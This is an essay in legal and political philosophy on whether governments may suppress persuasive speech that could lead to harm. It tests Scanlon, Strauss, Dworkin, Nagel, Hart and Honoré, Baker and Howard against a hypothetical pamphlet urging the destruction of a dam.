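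The Court soon became less certain. Weinberg (2016) traces the change in *On Commercial—and Corporate—Speech*. In 1980 the justices struck down a New York ban on advertisements encouraging electricity use, but only because the ban was so broad that it covered products that would have saved energy. They seemed willing to let a state influence what people bought by limiting the advertisements they saw. They went further in *Posadas de Puerto Rico Associates v. Tourism Co.* (1986), upholding Puerto Rico's restrictions on casino advertising aimed at its own residents. Puerto Rico allowed casinos, but it thought the advertising would make residents gamble more and lead to crime and corruption.

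That decision was still good law when Strauss published his article in 1991, though it was wrong under his principle. Advertising law has since moved closer to the principle. In 1996 the Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising the price of alcohol, though the justices couldn't agree on a single line of reasoning. The main sentence of *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) closely resembles Strauss's principle.

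*Sorrell* was about pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribes. Companies such as IMS Health bought these records and supplied analyses of them to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. One of its arguments was that the visits led doctors to prescribe expensive brand-name drugs when cheaper ones would do. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied for the majority that if the visits changed what doctors prescribed, this was because doctors found them persuasive. He wrote that, except in very different circumstances, "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". The dissenting justices thought Vermont was simply regulating a business.

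In both cases, the hearer's decision could harm someone else. A patient who valued the careful pharmacist might find the shop closed because other people had gone elsewhere, and patients and insurers pay for what doctors prescribe. So the Court was not just objecting to paternalism. But an inflated drug bill is much less serious than a flooded village, and it is easier to disregard the fear of persuasion when the feared result is mild.

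Weinberg doubts that the Court has justified its approach to advertising. Blackmun pointed out that the poor, the sick and the old needed to know drug prices, but legislators normally decide how much cheap medicine matters. Weinberg also finds it strange that governments may regulate misleading advertisements very freely, while truthful ones now get nearly as much protection as political speech. Listener autonomy explains this contrast better than the importance of cheap medicine does, because a misleading advertisement and a ban on a truthful one both interfere with the customer's judgment. But the autonomy argument doesn't explain why politicians may mislead people more freely than pharmacists may.

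### Suppression and lying

People often defend the courts' approach by arguing that suppression is unnecessary because counter-speech will cure any harm the speech might do. The best-known statement of this idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's in 1927, that the remedy for dangerous advocacy, if there is time, is "more speech, not enforced silence". Strauss discusses this argument but does not base his principle on it.

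The hope of a successful reply is a poor reason for leaving the pamphlet alone, because sometimes a reply won't work. The engineers' figures might convince everyone in the valley except the man with the dynamite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few contemporary writers believe that open debate inevitably leads to the victory of correct views, and a good deal of psychological research counts against it. Some of what makes the pamphlet persuasive is also true, since the dam did drown a valley and the petitions did fail. If the pamphlet were protected only because a reply might succeed, officials could seize it as soon as they showed that their reply had failed. Readers would then lose the protection while the pamphlet was still convincing people, which is the only time they need it.

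Strauss argues instead that suppressing persuasive speech wrongs people in some of the ways that lying to them does. Suppose an official learns that the reader is considering an attack and tells him, falsely, that the water company will remove the dam next spring. The reader believes this and puts the dynamite away. He thinks he is pursuing his own aims, but the official chose the result and gave him the beliefs that would produce it. If the official had instead taken the pamphlet out of the reader's letterbox a month earlier, the reader would again have reached the conclusion the official wanted, from materials the official had selected. *Reinvigorating Autonomy* (Wells 1997) quotes Strauss's complaint that violations of the principle "manipulate people by, in part, taking over their thinking processes".

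Unlike Scanlon's argument, Strauss's doesn't depend on a theory of legitimate government. Strauss asks what the official has done to the reader. Almost everyone already believes it is wrong to manipulate people with lies, whatever they think of the state's authority.

But seizing a pamphlet differs from telling a lie in two important ways. A lie usually works only if it stays secret, whereas a government can announce that it has banned a pamphlet that argues for blowing up the dam, so readers know that something is missing and roughly what it said. Seizing the pamphlet also withholds an argument rather than giving people a false belief, and governments withhold information all the time by not publishing it. The comparison with lying is most convincing when an official intercepts something that one person is offering to another, in order to control what the second person will conclude. It's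 weaker when the ban is public and the banned argument is easy to reconstruct.

The comparison also suggests that the principle has limits. Most people would tell the lie about next spring if it were the only way to save the villages, without feeling very guilty. If suppression is wrong in the way lying is, it should sometimes be permissible for the same reason. Strauss accepts this and lets the government depart from the principle when the consequences of obeying it would be too severe.

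### The libertarian bias

If the government wrongs people by taking over their thinking, private parties can presumably wrong them in the same way. Suppose the town council leaves the pamphlet alone, but the water company buys every copy and pulps it. The company also owns the only local newspaper, which prints nothing against the dam. Readers lose the same argument they would have lost to a censor, because a company with a stake in their conclusions has suppressed it. Yet the persuasion principle doesn't rule out what the company did, because it applies only to the government.

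Strauss admits that the principle has what one might call a libertarian bias, since it covers only wrongs by governments and neglects comparable wrongs by private parties. The bias also affects how the principle treats attempts to help. Suppose the council orders the newspaper to print a page of readers' letters about the dam each week, and to drop some of its own editorials to make room. Under the principle, the order can count as a wrong if the council objects to what the editorials might persuade people to do, but the principle cannot account for what readers gain by hearing the other side.

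This was a major dispute among American legal scholars in the 1980s and 1990s. Wells describes critics such as Owen Fiss and Cass Sunstein, who argued that large media companies and wealthy speakers could distort public debate as badly as any government regulation. Fiss thought the state could sometimes promote free speech. Wells blames both sides for treating autonomy as the freedom of isolated speakers to say what they please. She prefers an idea of autonomy, which she traces to Kant, that requires everyone to respect everyone else's dignity. Under that idea, the water company would have duties to its readers too.

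Correcting the bias requires somebody to decide which private speech is distorting the debate. In 1990 the Supreme Court accepted that corporations might distort political debate by spending heavily on it. Weinberg thinks this idea deservedly made little headway, because nobody has found a good way to distinguish the corporations whose speech governments might restrain from newspapers and broadcasters, which are also corporations but whose speech the public values. A government that drew this distinction itself could use it to restrain its critics. This is a good reason for a rule that binds only governments, but it comes from distrust of officials. Listener autonomy gives no reason to object more when a council destroys a pamphlet than when a company does.

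### Comparing the two principles

| | Scanlon (1972) | Strauss (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| What does it bar? | Counting two harms in favour of a legal restriction: hearers' own false beliefs, and acts that the expression merely convinced them were worth doing | Suppressing speech because it is likely to persuade people to do something the government considers harmful |
| Whom does it bind? | Any government that claims authority over autonomous citizens | Government; his evidence comes from American constitutional law |
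| Can anything override it? | A grave emergency may justify suspending it | Yes, if the consequences of following it would be too severe |
| How does it treat falsehood? | Harm to the people who believe the falsehood never counts; harm to others, as in libel, may count | It does not protect lies, which interfere with hearers' reasoning as suppression does |
| What grounds it? | The limits that equal, autonomous citizens would have to place on a government's authority | The wrong of manipulating people by controlling what they reason from |

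The two principles give the same answer about the dam pamphlet as long as its author is honest. They differ when the speaker lies. Suppose a company sells river water as a cure for arthritis, knowing that it is useless, and the buyers lose only the chance of a better treatment. On a strict reading of Scanlon's principle, the government can't count that loss as a reason to ban the claim. Strauss's principle can allow a ban, because the company is doing to its customers what a censor does. American law is closer to Strauss on this point. According to Varat (2006), it protects statements of opinion absolutely but presumes that factual statements get no protection if the speaker knows they are false or doesn't care whether they are.

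### Dworkin and Nagel on insult

In *Freedom's Law* (1996), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that morally responsible people insist on making up their own minds about justice, faith and how to live. He argued that a government "insults its citizens, and denies their moral responsibility" if it decides that it can't trust them with opinions that might lead them to dangerous convictions (quoted in Simpson 2013, *Intellectual Agency and Responsibility for Belief in Free Speech Theory*).

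In 1995, the philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a fuller account, based on the idea of status. Most people think it would be wrong to kill one person to save five. Nagel explained this by saying that each person is inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them merely because it would do more good overall. He thought people's minds have a similar status, in that each person is responsible for accepting or rejecting arguments for themselves, including arguments that others consider pernicious. If a government may withhold such arguments whenever the benefits are large enough, all its citizens have a lower status, including those who would never have read them.

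Every law interferes with people, but a threat of prison leaves them free to consider whether to commit a crime. Nagel can use this to distinguish censorship from ordinary punishment, much as Scanlon did. Bishop (2024), in *Adding Insult to Injury*, accepts this distinction but denies that censorship has to be degrading or insulting.

One way to insult people is to judge that they are bad at something. Speed limits and food labels also imply that people make mistakes, but Bishop doesn't rely on that comparison alone, because people are prouder of some abilities than of others. It hurts more to hear that you can't look after your children than that you drive too fast, and people may be especially proud of their ability to make up their own minds. But Bishop argues that a low assessment is no insult if the task is hard and errors are normal. A doctoral student, for example, has no reason to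 feel insulted when a supervisor covers the thesis in red ink. People also make mistakes about vaccines or immigration, because the subjects are technical and everyone has biases. Others are vulnerable because of their situation, such as seriously ill believers whom preachers persuade to donate the money they need for treatment.

The thesis example shows that officials can have a realistic opinion of citizens without despising them, but not that they may act on that opinion however they like. The supervisor returns the thesis with comments and the student decides what to do about them, so the comments are a form of counter-speech. A supervisor who removed books from the library because this student would probably misread them would cause much more offense, even if the prediction was right.

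Officials who seize the dam pamphlet have usually read it first, and they don't expect it to persuade them to blow up a dam. If everybody reasons badly about dams, so do the officials, and they need to explain why they may read what others may not. Sometimes they can, for example because they have engineers to consult and plenty of time. But in the Puerto Rican case, the government restricted casino advertising aimed at residents while leaving the casinos free to attract tourists. Residents could reasonably have asked why tourists were thought better able to resist gambling.

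Bishop finds two possible complaints in Nagel's argument about status. The first is that censorship takes away a status citizens would otherwise have had. Bishop replies that a narrow, carefully worded law takes away very little, and that having some arguments partly blocked is nothing like being liable to torture. The law also gives citizens something in return. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that if others may sacrifice people to save lives, each person becomes less inviolable but more "saveable". Likewise, if the government may seize the pamphlet, people in the villages below the dam become harder to endanger, which also recognises their importance. Bishop claims only that this gain partly compensates for the loss.

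The other complaint is that the lower status doesn't fit what people really are. This would be a serious objection if people were intellectually inviolable, but whether they are is the point in dispute. Bishop is right that someone who doesn't already believe they are will find little in Nagel's argument to change their mind. Bishop adds that it isn't degrading to accept burdens for the sake of others, as people do when they pay taxes or turn down their music at night.

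Dworkin's complaint might instead be that censors fail to see citizens as thinking beings at all. Bishop answers that censors do see this, since they would have no reason to ban an argument if nobody could follow it. A defender of Dworkin can reply that a censor may recognise people's ability to think without respecting it. Bishop thinks that a government can respect people's independence of mind and give it great weight, while believing that other things, such as safety, sometimes matter more. Censorship might even protect independent thinking in the long run if the banned speech was frightening some people out of public discussion. Bishop concedes that a government insults its citizens when it exaggerates the danger of speech, or when it censors them because it doesn't care whether they think for themselves, and that this may be true of a good deal of actual censorship.

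Simpson raises a different objection to the insult argument. Dworkin's claim seems to depend on people largely controlling what they believe, and Simpson argues that they have much less control than such defenses of free speech assume. Simpson thinks the law should still hold people responsible for their beliefs, but doesn't think an exaggerated view of their control can justify free speech.

These criticisms do much less damage to Strauss's comparison with lying, because lying to someone need not involve a low opinion of them. People often lie to those whose judgment they respect, because they know the truth would lead them to an inconvenient conclusion. It is also wrong to lie to the gullible, who have very little control over what they believe. An official who takes the pamphlet out of a reader's letterbox may admire the reader's mind and be right about what the reader would do, but the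 official has still taken over part of the reader's thinking. Bishop's point about weight does apply here, since this kind of wrong can be serious and still matter less than a village. But a superintelligent ruler that judged its citizens accurately and without contempt would answer Dworkin's complaint and leave Strauss's unanswered.

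## Does the hearer's choice clear the speaker of blame?

Many people would say that the reader's choice clears the dam pamphlet's writer of blame. The writer never went near the dam, and the reader who attacked it was an adult who had a month to throw the pamphlet away instead. This defense doesn't require any theory about manipulation or the limits of government.

Blame matters a great deal to punishment, though it doesn't by itself settle whether officials may suppress the pamphlet. As the political philosopher Jeffrey Howard argues in *Free Speech and Hate Speech* (2019), a state can justify a criminal law only by showing that it enforces a duty people actually have. If the author broke no duty by persuading an adult to commit a crime, a court would not be justified in sending her to prison.

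### A free act breaks the chain

The fullest statement of the idea comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Every event depends on countless earlier ones, and they wanted to know how judges and ordinary people pick out a few of these as causes. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If the bracken catches fire and an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, he has burned down the forest. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down, even though there would have been no fire without the cigarette.

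Hart and Honoré thought that people trace a harm back through natural events until they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act, and normally stop there. The reader's attack meets all three conditions. Nobody threatened him, he had thought about it for weeks, and he knew about the villages. Suppose the attack succeeds and the flood kills eleven people. Under the doctrine, the reader caused their deaths, and the pamphlet is a background condition, as is the manufacture of the dynamite.

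The conditions are not always met. If the pamphlet had falsely claimed that the villages were already empty, the reader would not have known what he was doing, and his choice would not have cleared the author of blame.

Hart and Honoré distinguished between causing a harm and giving somebody a reason to do it, because a reason works only if the other person understands it and acts on it. But they accepted that someone who induces a crime by giving reasons can still be responsible for it. If a woman talks her lover into murdering her husband, she can be held responsible without proof that she caused the death in the way that poison does. So the doctrine rules out holding the author responsible for causing the flood, but not for persuading someone else to cause it.

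In a 1978 article, Baker argued that speech normally does harm only through the hearer's acceptance of it. Unlike a falling rock, a pamphlet can cause a dam to break only if a reader adopts its view as his own. The reader's conduct then expresses his own values, and Baker thought that respecting his autonomy means treating the harm as his. Moles Velazquez calls the liberal assumption behind such arguments a principle of discontinuous responsibility, and doubts that people control their behaviour as fully as it requires.

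Even if they do, Baker's argument has a gap. He is right that the attack belongs to the reader. A court that acquitted the reader because the pamphlet was so eloquent would be treating him as the author's tool, and he might reasonably resent that despite being acquitted. But the author is blameless only if the attack belongs to the reader alone, and Baker's point about acceptance doesn't show that it does.

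### Blame is not a fixed quantity

A speaker can be to blame for urging violence while the hearer is to blame for listening, and the hearer's blame does not reduce the speaker's. Howard claims that philosophers widely reject the opposing view, that the hearer's choice clears the speaker, and he cites three of them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who generally opposed government restrictions, rejected the idea that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left for one person once another has taken some. Robert Amdur, in a 1980 critique of Scanlon, and Michael Zimmerman, in a 1985 article on intervening agents, also denied that one person's responsibility simply displaces another's.

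Criminal courts generally don't reduce one person's blame because others share it. If ten people beat a man to death, the judge doesn't divide a single murder sentence among them.

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total, which may be why the bucket seems such a natural picture. If the flood does £30 million of damage, the villagers can collect no more than £30 million in total from the reader and the author, and whatever one pays, the other no longer owes. But a fixed total doesn't mean that a court has to make the reader pay all of it.

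Howard, following the philosopher Victor Tadros, suggests that it may be worse to bring about a killing through someone else's wrongdoing than to kill directly, because doing so adds another wrong to the world. The villagers might find this a little strange, since they have more reason to care about the water than about how many people did wrong. In one respect, though, publishing the pamphlet is less bad than lighting the fuse, because most readers will refuse to do what it recommends. That makes the harm less likely and can make publishing less reckless, depending on what the author could expect beforehand. But it doesn't mean that a reader who accepts the argument relieves the author of blame.

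### Same pamphlet, different authors

One can test the claim about intervening choice by changing only the author's state of mind. In each version of the case, the author publishes the same words, and the same reader thinks them over for a month and then floods the same villages.

The careless author writes her pamphlet for the thirty members of her fishing club. It never occurs to her that anyone might act on it, although a more attentive person would have noticed that one member had been asking about explosives all winter.

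The reckless author does see the danger. After the first printing, a stranger writes to her that somebody should have done this years ago and asks which train stops nearest the dam. She thinks he may well mean it. She doesn't want anyone to get hurt, but the pamphlet is finally drawing attention to the river, so she prints another five hundred copies.

The purposeful author wants the dam destroyed. She posts copies to the people she considers angry enough to do it.

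Most people would blame the careless author slightly or not at all, the reckless author much more, and the purposeful author perhaps as much as the reader. But if the reader's choice cleared the author of blame, it would clear all three equally, because the reader makes the same choice in each case. If the careless author has an excuse, it is that she didn't realise what might happen.

Baker's defenders could say that people blame the purposeful author for what she wanted and for posting the pamphlets, but not for the eleven deaths, since she would have been just as wicked if the reader had lost his nerve. She would have been, but so would the reader if his detonator had failed, and hardly anyone thinks that clears him of blame for the deaths when it works. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Whichever side is right, the argument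 gives no reason to clear the author of blame for the deaths but not the reader. Defenders who make this argument also concede that she did wrong by publishing, which is enough to show that she broke a duty.

### Enthusiasm, foresight and risk

Dissenting in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), Justice Holmes wrote that "every idea is an incitement", and that the only difference between expressing an opinion and inciting in the narrower sense is the speaker's enthusiasm for the result. By that test, an author who wants the harm incites it, while a reckless author, who hopes nobody will get hurt, may only be expressing an opinion.

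In *Incitement, Enthusiasm, and the Dangers of Negligent Protest*, Inazu (2025) agrees that every idea can incite but thinks Holmes neglected the audience. He begins with Walter Chaplinsky, a Jehovah's Witness who called a city marshal a "damned racketeer" in the street in 1940. The Supreme Court had no doubt that such words were likely to provoke an average person to violence. When Inazu teaches the case, he shouts the same words at a nearby law student, and so far no student has responded by hitting him.

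Inazu points out that hearers have their own agency and help determine what a speaker's words come to mean and what effects they have. Both are harder to predict with a crowd, and harder still with a movement that lasts for months, because people who join later may interpret the words in ways the speaker never imagined. Inazu claims that speakers often can't know what hearers will do and that the law shouldn't treat them as if they can, but not that a hearer's choice automatically makes the speaker innocent. Inazu's argument fits the pamphlet's different authors much better than Baker's does, because it would help the angler but not someone who knew exactly who would open her letters.

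Inazu worries about *Mckesson v. Doe*, in which a federal appeals court suggested that a protest organiser could be personally liable for what another protester did. The court's theory was negligence, which depends on what a reasonable organiser would have foreseen, so it could apply to people who, like the careless author, meant no harm. The trial court later ruled for the organiser, but the appeals court's theory has not been overturned.

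Inazu argues that foreseeability alone is not enough for liability and proposes a recklessness standard, under which an organiser would be liable only if they were aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The proposal draws on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats. According to *Fear and Free Speech*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in that case to show that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" of making the target fear for their safety, partly because the Court worried about speakers' own fear of punishment.

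Inazu also considers Donald Trump's words to supporters before they rioted at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He regards the riot as a violent assault on a core function of democratic government. But he finds it far from clear that Trump was enthusiastic about that result, and suspects that the liberties that ought to protect the organiser in *Mckesson* may also protect Trump. Comparing the two cases is useful because few people sympathise with both men, but a rule about speakers' responsibility has to apply to both.

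If courts extended Inazu's standard to pamphlets, the careless author would go free and the reckless and purposeful authors might not. *Brandenburg* would protect all of them, because the reader waited a month. The Millian principle and the persuasion principle would also protect them all. All of these rules protect some authors who are to blame, so the author's innocence can't be the reason for the protection.

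### Howard's duty not to incite

On June 17, 2015, Dylann Roof sat through an hour of Bible study at the Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina, and then shot nine parishioners dead. Howard's *Should we ban dangerous speech?* describes a manifesto in which Roof named the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens as an influence. The site listed crimes by black Americans against white Americans, defended segregation and urged readers to oppose any mixing of the races. Howard writes that, for all anyone knows, the nine parishioners would still be alive if Roof had never read such things.

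That claim is cautious, and Howard admits that it's hard to say who first made Roof a white supremacist. As Howard describes it, the site told readers that black people were dangerous, but Roof had to conclude for himself that he should go to a church and shoot them. The dam pamphlet, by contrast, recommends the act that its reader commits. Anyone who thinks that the site's publishers share the blame for Charleston should therefore find it easier to blame the purposeful author for the flood.

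Howard concludes that people have a moral duty not to preach hatred and violence. Unless they have a compelling reason, they owe it to innocent people not to say things that risk inspiring others to harm them. Howard discusses the subject at greater length in *Dangerous Speech* (2019). The book *Setting Fire to Reason* (2026) uses incitement as the main example in a general theory of speakers' rights and duties. It rejects both the view that free speech is nearly absolute and the view that governments should ban harmful speech on a large scale.

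Much depends on what counts as a compelling reason. Howard, in *Is dangerous speech free speech?*, gives the example of tabloid articles that smear migrants and lead to discrimination and abuse. By contrast, an accurate report that the water company threw a petition with forty thousand signatures into a skip might make more people want to attack the dam than the pamphlet does, but a journalist surely has no duty to suppress it. The obvious explanation is that readers have a strong interest in knowing how the company treats them. They may also have an interest in hearing what people who have given up on petitions think should happen next, which would give the pamphlet's author some defence too.

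The duty alone therefore can't settle whether the pamphlet deserves protection, because we have to know how much free speech matters before we can say how far the duty extends. Howard recognises this and asks whether the right to free speech covers a kind of expression before asking whether people have a duty to avoid it. But he also reasonably asks the pamphlet's defenders how anyone can have a right to publish something they have a duty not to publish.

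An act can be wrong even if it would also be wrong to prevent it. For example, it is wrong to vote for a terrible candidate to spite a neighbour, but it would also be wrong to take the voter's ballot paper away.

### Does the author wrong the reader too?

Stanhope (2019), in *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment*, disputes a different argument, which Howard published in 2016. Stanhope imagines that wicked Barry encourages impressionable Carl, without brainwashing him, to kidnap and torture innocent Leila. Stanhope agrees that Carl is responsible if he does it, and that Barry also wrongs Leila. They disagree about whether Barry wrongs Carl too, so Stanhope's reply does not affect the villagers' complaint against the author.

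Howard had argued that someone who makes it more likely that Carl will act wrongly fails to respect Carl's moral capacities. People can reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions, a capacity the philosopher John Rawls called the first moral power. Howard thought that this capacity is valuable largely because it enables people to act rightly. He applied the same reasoning to police who entrap suspects, and to governments whose neglect of schools and jobs foreseeably pushes people into gangs.

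If this were correct, the reader of the dam pamphlet would have a complaint against its author, based on his standing as a moral agent. Respect for hearers would then be a reason to keep certain arguments from them, whereas Scanlon and Strauss thought it was a reason not to restrict those arguments.

Stanhope replies that people exercise their agency when they reason about how to treat others, whether or not they reach the right answer. Liberals already accept something similar about private life, since they don't defend the freedom to choose a career or a religion on the ground that people usually choose well. According to Stanhope, respecting somebody's moral judgment mainly involves making sure they have what they need to use it, such as food, sleep, a decent education, political liberties and freedom from indoctrination. It may even involve leaving them free to make some wrong choices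 that affect other people, such as breaking a promise, though not to commit murder.

This seems right about a pamphlet that sets out an argument. Its author asked the reader to use his judgment, and the reader used it badly. It seems less convincing about someone who waits until a recovering gambler is drunk and lonely before suggesting a night at the casino. Stanhope allows that there may be a better version of Howard's argument, based on the idea that moral reasoning aims at right action and that it is wrong to interfere with that aim, but he has not found one that persuades him. For now, the villagers have a much more secure complaint against the purposeful author than the reader does.

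### What blame means for the Millian principle

Scanlon used the example of the bank robber's adviser to show that his view fits ordinary ideas about legal responsibility, but also said his principle goes beyond questions of responsibility. Many accounts leave out this remark, although it changes which objections matter.

Officials could ban the nerve gas recipe even if its inventor weren't responsible for any of the murders, so a speaker's innocence doesn't always protect the speech.

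Suppose the pamphlet's author lied about the villages being empty in order to overcome the reader's scruples. She is to blame for the deaths on almost any account, including Hart and Honoré's. Yet on a strict reading of Scanlon's principle, the government may not count those deaths as a reason for banning the pamphlet, because the lie contributed to them only by making the attack seem worth carrying out. One may well take this as a reason to reject the principle, as Strauss's exception for lies suggests. But the author's guilt doesn't show that Scanlon contradicted himself, since he never said that speech is protected only when the speaker is blameless.

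Scanlon can therefore accept everything that Nozick and Zimmerman said about shared responsibility. He can accept that the adviser is as guilty as the getaway driver, if that is the right answer to the MIT OpenCourseWare question. He can also accept that the people who ran the website mentioned in Roof's manifesto violated a duty to the dead. None of these claims is about which reasons a government may act on, which is the subject of his principle.

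The remark doesn't help Baker, because his argument does depend on attributing the harm to the hearer. Nor does it answer critics who attack Scanlon's account of government directly. Amdur, for instance, also argued that autonomous citizens would want protection from people incited by speech, and that objection doesn't depend on who is to blame. The remark leaves the rest of Howard's case intact too, since he denies that listener autonomy gives hate speech much claim to protection.

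The remark also raises a difficulty. Simpson points out that free speech theory uses the idea of people governing their own minds both to justify free speech and to help the law decide who answers for the harm that speech does. The second use is more familiar. Most people who like Scanlon's verdict on the bank robber probably like it because the robber was the one who committed the robbery. If that isn't what protects the adviser, they need another reason to accept the verdict.

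### Guilty authors whom the law should leave alone

Even someone who rejects the Millian principle may think that the law should not punish the purposeful author. One reason is that if a court convicts that author, the angler at the fishing club may decide not to write about the dam at all, because she can't be certain that a jury would believe she meant no harm. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The entry on free speech in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Howard also wrote, describes a common response, which is to leave some harmful speech unpunished so that innocent speakers have breathing space. Some theorists would punish speakers only if they specifically intended the harm. The reckless author would then go unpunished in order to protect speakers like the angler, whether or not the author deserved punishment.

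The entry distinguishes two questions about the burdens a speech law imposes. The first is whether the people it targets can complain about how it treats them. Someone who has broken a serious duty may have no complaint about a proportionate penalty. The second is whether the law's side effects on everyone else are acceptable. A ban on inciting pamphlets could be fair to an author who intends to incite harm and still be a bad law because it deters people from printing harmless pamphlets.

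Officials may also misuse the law. An article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog mostly by law professors, argues from Holmes's remark in *Gitlow* that if every idea is potentially an incitement, a government with unlimited power to punish incitement can get rid of any idea it dislikes. Howard takes this danger seriously, though he thinks Europe's experience with hate speech laws suggests that responsible enforcement is at least possible. He adds that even a well-drafted law might fail, because it could antagonise the people it was meant to restrain, or because arguing with them would have worked better.

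None of these reasons gives the purposeful author a right to publish. She benefits from a rule that exists to protect other people. If officials could identify her with certainty and punish her without frightening the angler, and if no reply to the pamphlet would have worked, there would be no case for leaving her alone.

Howard mentions in a footnote, but doesn't pursue, the possibility that she has a duty not to publish and that the right to free speech only forbids others to enforce it. Scanlon's principle would support something close to this when the government's only reason for enforcing the duty is that readers might agree with her. The principle would do so for the readers' sake, so it would apply even if officials never misjudged anyone's guilt. Her readers could object to the law even if she deserved her prison sentence.

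## Why did Scanlon abandon the principle, and can it be defended?

Scanlon gave up the Millian principle within a decade of publishing it. He did so because he found that it ruled out some ordinary laws he thought a free society could have, not because he had decided to blame speakers for what their hearers do.

### Cowboys and arthritis cures

In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1978), Scanlon admitted that he could hardly reconcile the principle with laws against deceptive advertising or with the ban on cigarette advertising on television. Godfrey-Smith, who quotes the passage, adds that cigarette advertisements need not be deceptive.

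The clause about false beliefs conflicts with laws against deceptive advertising, such as one against selling river water as a cure for arthritis. The clause about persuaded acts conflicts with the ban on cigarette advertising. Suppose a commercial shows a cowboy enjoying a cigarette at sunset, makes no false claim, and supplies nobody with cigarettes. If it contributes to deaths from lung cancer, it does so by making smoking seem worth doing, so the government may not count those deaths as a reason for the ban. Strauss's exception for lies would allow the law against the false arthritis cure but not a ban on the cowboy commercial.

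Scanlon could have kept the principle and given up the laws. But he had supported the principle partly by pointing to verdicts most people accept, such as that a government may ban the nerve gas recipe but not the theological tract. To be consistent, he also had to count the principle's implausible verdicts against it.

Scanlon could also have added an exception for advertising, but that would not be enough to fix his argument if it fails there. The argument applied to anyone deciding what to believe, and people are still autonomous when they shop at a chemist's.

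### Unlimited costs

Scanlon also asked in 1978 why a society should bear "unlimited costs" for the sake of expression, as long as they arise in the two ways his principle describes. Under that principle, a single death made possible by the gate codes would be a reason to restrict the edition of the dam pamphlet that has them on the back, but eleven hundred deaths brought about by the argument on the front would not.

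In 1972 Scanlon answered that autonomous citizens could not give a government the authority to restrict speech because of such deaths. As Godfrey-Smith says, anyone who accepts that Kantian argument must also accept its result. Those less sure of the argument will want to know what readers gain that could justify allowing the deaths.

"Unlimited" is a slight exaggeration, since Scanlon allowed that a grave enough emergency might justify suspending the principle. But Cohen-Almagor (2019), in *Racism and hate speech*, complains that Scanlon never properly explained what would count as a near catastrophe, so we can't tell whether a few flooded villages would be enough. An exception for emergencies also does nothing about harms that build up slowly. Cohen-Almagor cites a finding by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors extremists, that users of the white supremacist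 website Stormfront murdered nearly a hundred people between 2009 and 2014. The figure doesn't show how many of the killers the site had persuaded, but suppose it had persuaded those responsible for half the murders. Fifty murders over several years might never amount to an emergency, and the principle would then give them no weight.

Cohen-Almagor, who corresponded with Scanlon about these changes of mind, reports that Scanlon came to think it a mistake to treat autonomy as a filter that removes certain harms before any weighing begins. He now wanted to include those harms in the weighing.

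### What goes on the scales

On Scanlon's later view, freedom of expression is a set of limits on what governments may do to regulate expression. The limits have to be necessary for protecting certain important interests, and they have to protect them at a tolerable cost to other interests. Scanlon lists the interests under three headings, following his 1978 paper:

- Speakers want access to the means of expression. They may want to criticise officials, find people who share their religion or their taste in art, or simply bear witness to what they believe.
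- Audiences want information and opinions on all these subjects, so that they are in a good position to make up their own minds.
- Bystanders benefit from living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture, even if they never make a speech or listen to one.

Bystanders, such as the villagers below the dam, can also have reasons to want less speech. To decide whether to allow a ban on the pamphlet, Scanlon would now consider the author's interest in changing policy on the river, the readers' interest in hearing the case, and the villagers' interest in not drowning. He would ask how much each interest matters and whether a power to ban such pamphlets would really threaten or protect it. He admits this is messier than looking for a single value that settles everything.

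In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Scanlon argued in 1978 that laws against false advertising are acceptable because there are fairly clear tests of truth about products, and because governments are less partisan about competing companies than about competing religions or parties. This argument covers the arthritis cure, since a government probably doesn't mind which remedy sells best. It is weaker for false statements about dams because, although an inspector can test the river water, the government would quite often own the dam and have an interest in what people say about it.

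The weighing is harder when a lot is at stake on both sides. Howard objects that balancing tends to give either no clear answer or one that depends on people's differing intuitions about how much each value weighs. Cohen-Almagor also favours balancing, but thinks that Scanlon sometimes protects speakers at the expense of the people they attack. Moles Velazquez thinks speakers' interests count only if they are just. That brings back a filter, though this one excludes some of the speaker's interests. It wouldn't exclude the interest of a curious reader who has no intention of attacking anything.

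### "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?"

In 2011 Scanlon used this question as a heading and described what followed as a rant. His main complaint was that people use the word "autonomy" for too many things. It can mean an ability to make good decisions, which free speech improves by giving people more information. It can also mean a liberty that others shouldn't interfere with, or a person's responsibility for what they believe and do. Suppose twenty groups with loudspeakers occupy the town square. The speakers want the freedom to advocate their causes, and the audience wants enough quiet to think. Scanlon points out that calling both "autonomy" doesn't help decide what to do about the loudspeakers.

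Scanlon's early argument relied on hearers' responsibility for their beliefs. He later found it implausibly broad, even when nobody is confused about the word "autonomy", because it applies to buyers of medicine as much as to voters.

But he kept one of its most important results, that governments may not restrict political speech to keep citizens from forming false beliefs. He thinks people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and that giving governments the power to do this would clearly threaten that interest. He even agrees with the legal scholar James Weinstein that his old rule about false beliefs is not too strong if it applies only to public discourse. He now treats the rule as a conclusion about which powers are too dangerous to grant, whereas in 1972 he derived it from what any justification had to assume about hearers.

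This concession may not help the dam pamphlet much. It is about false beliefs, but the villagers are complaining about an act that the pamphlet persuaded someone to commit. Advice to use dynamite is also hardly discussion of how citizens should govern themselves.

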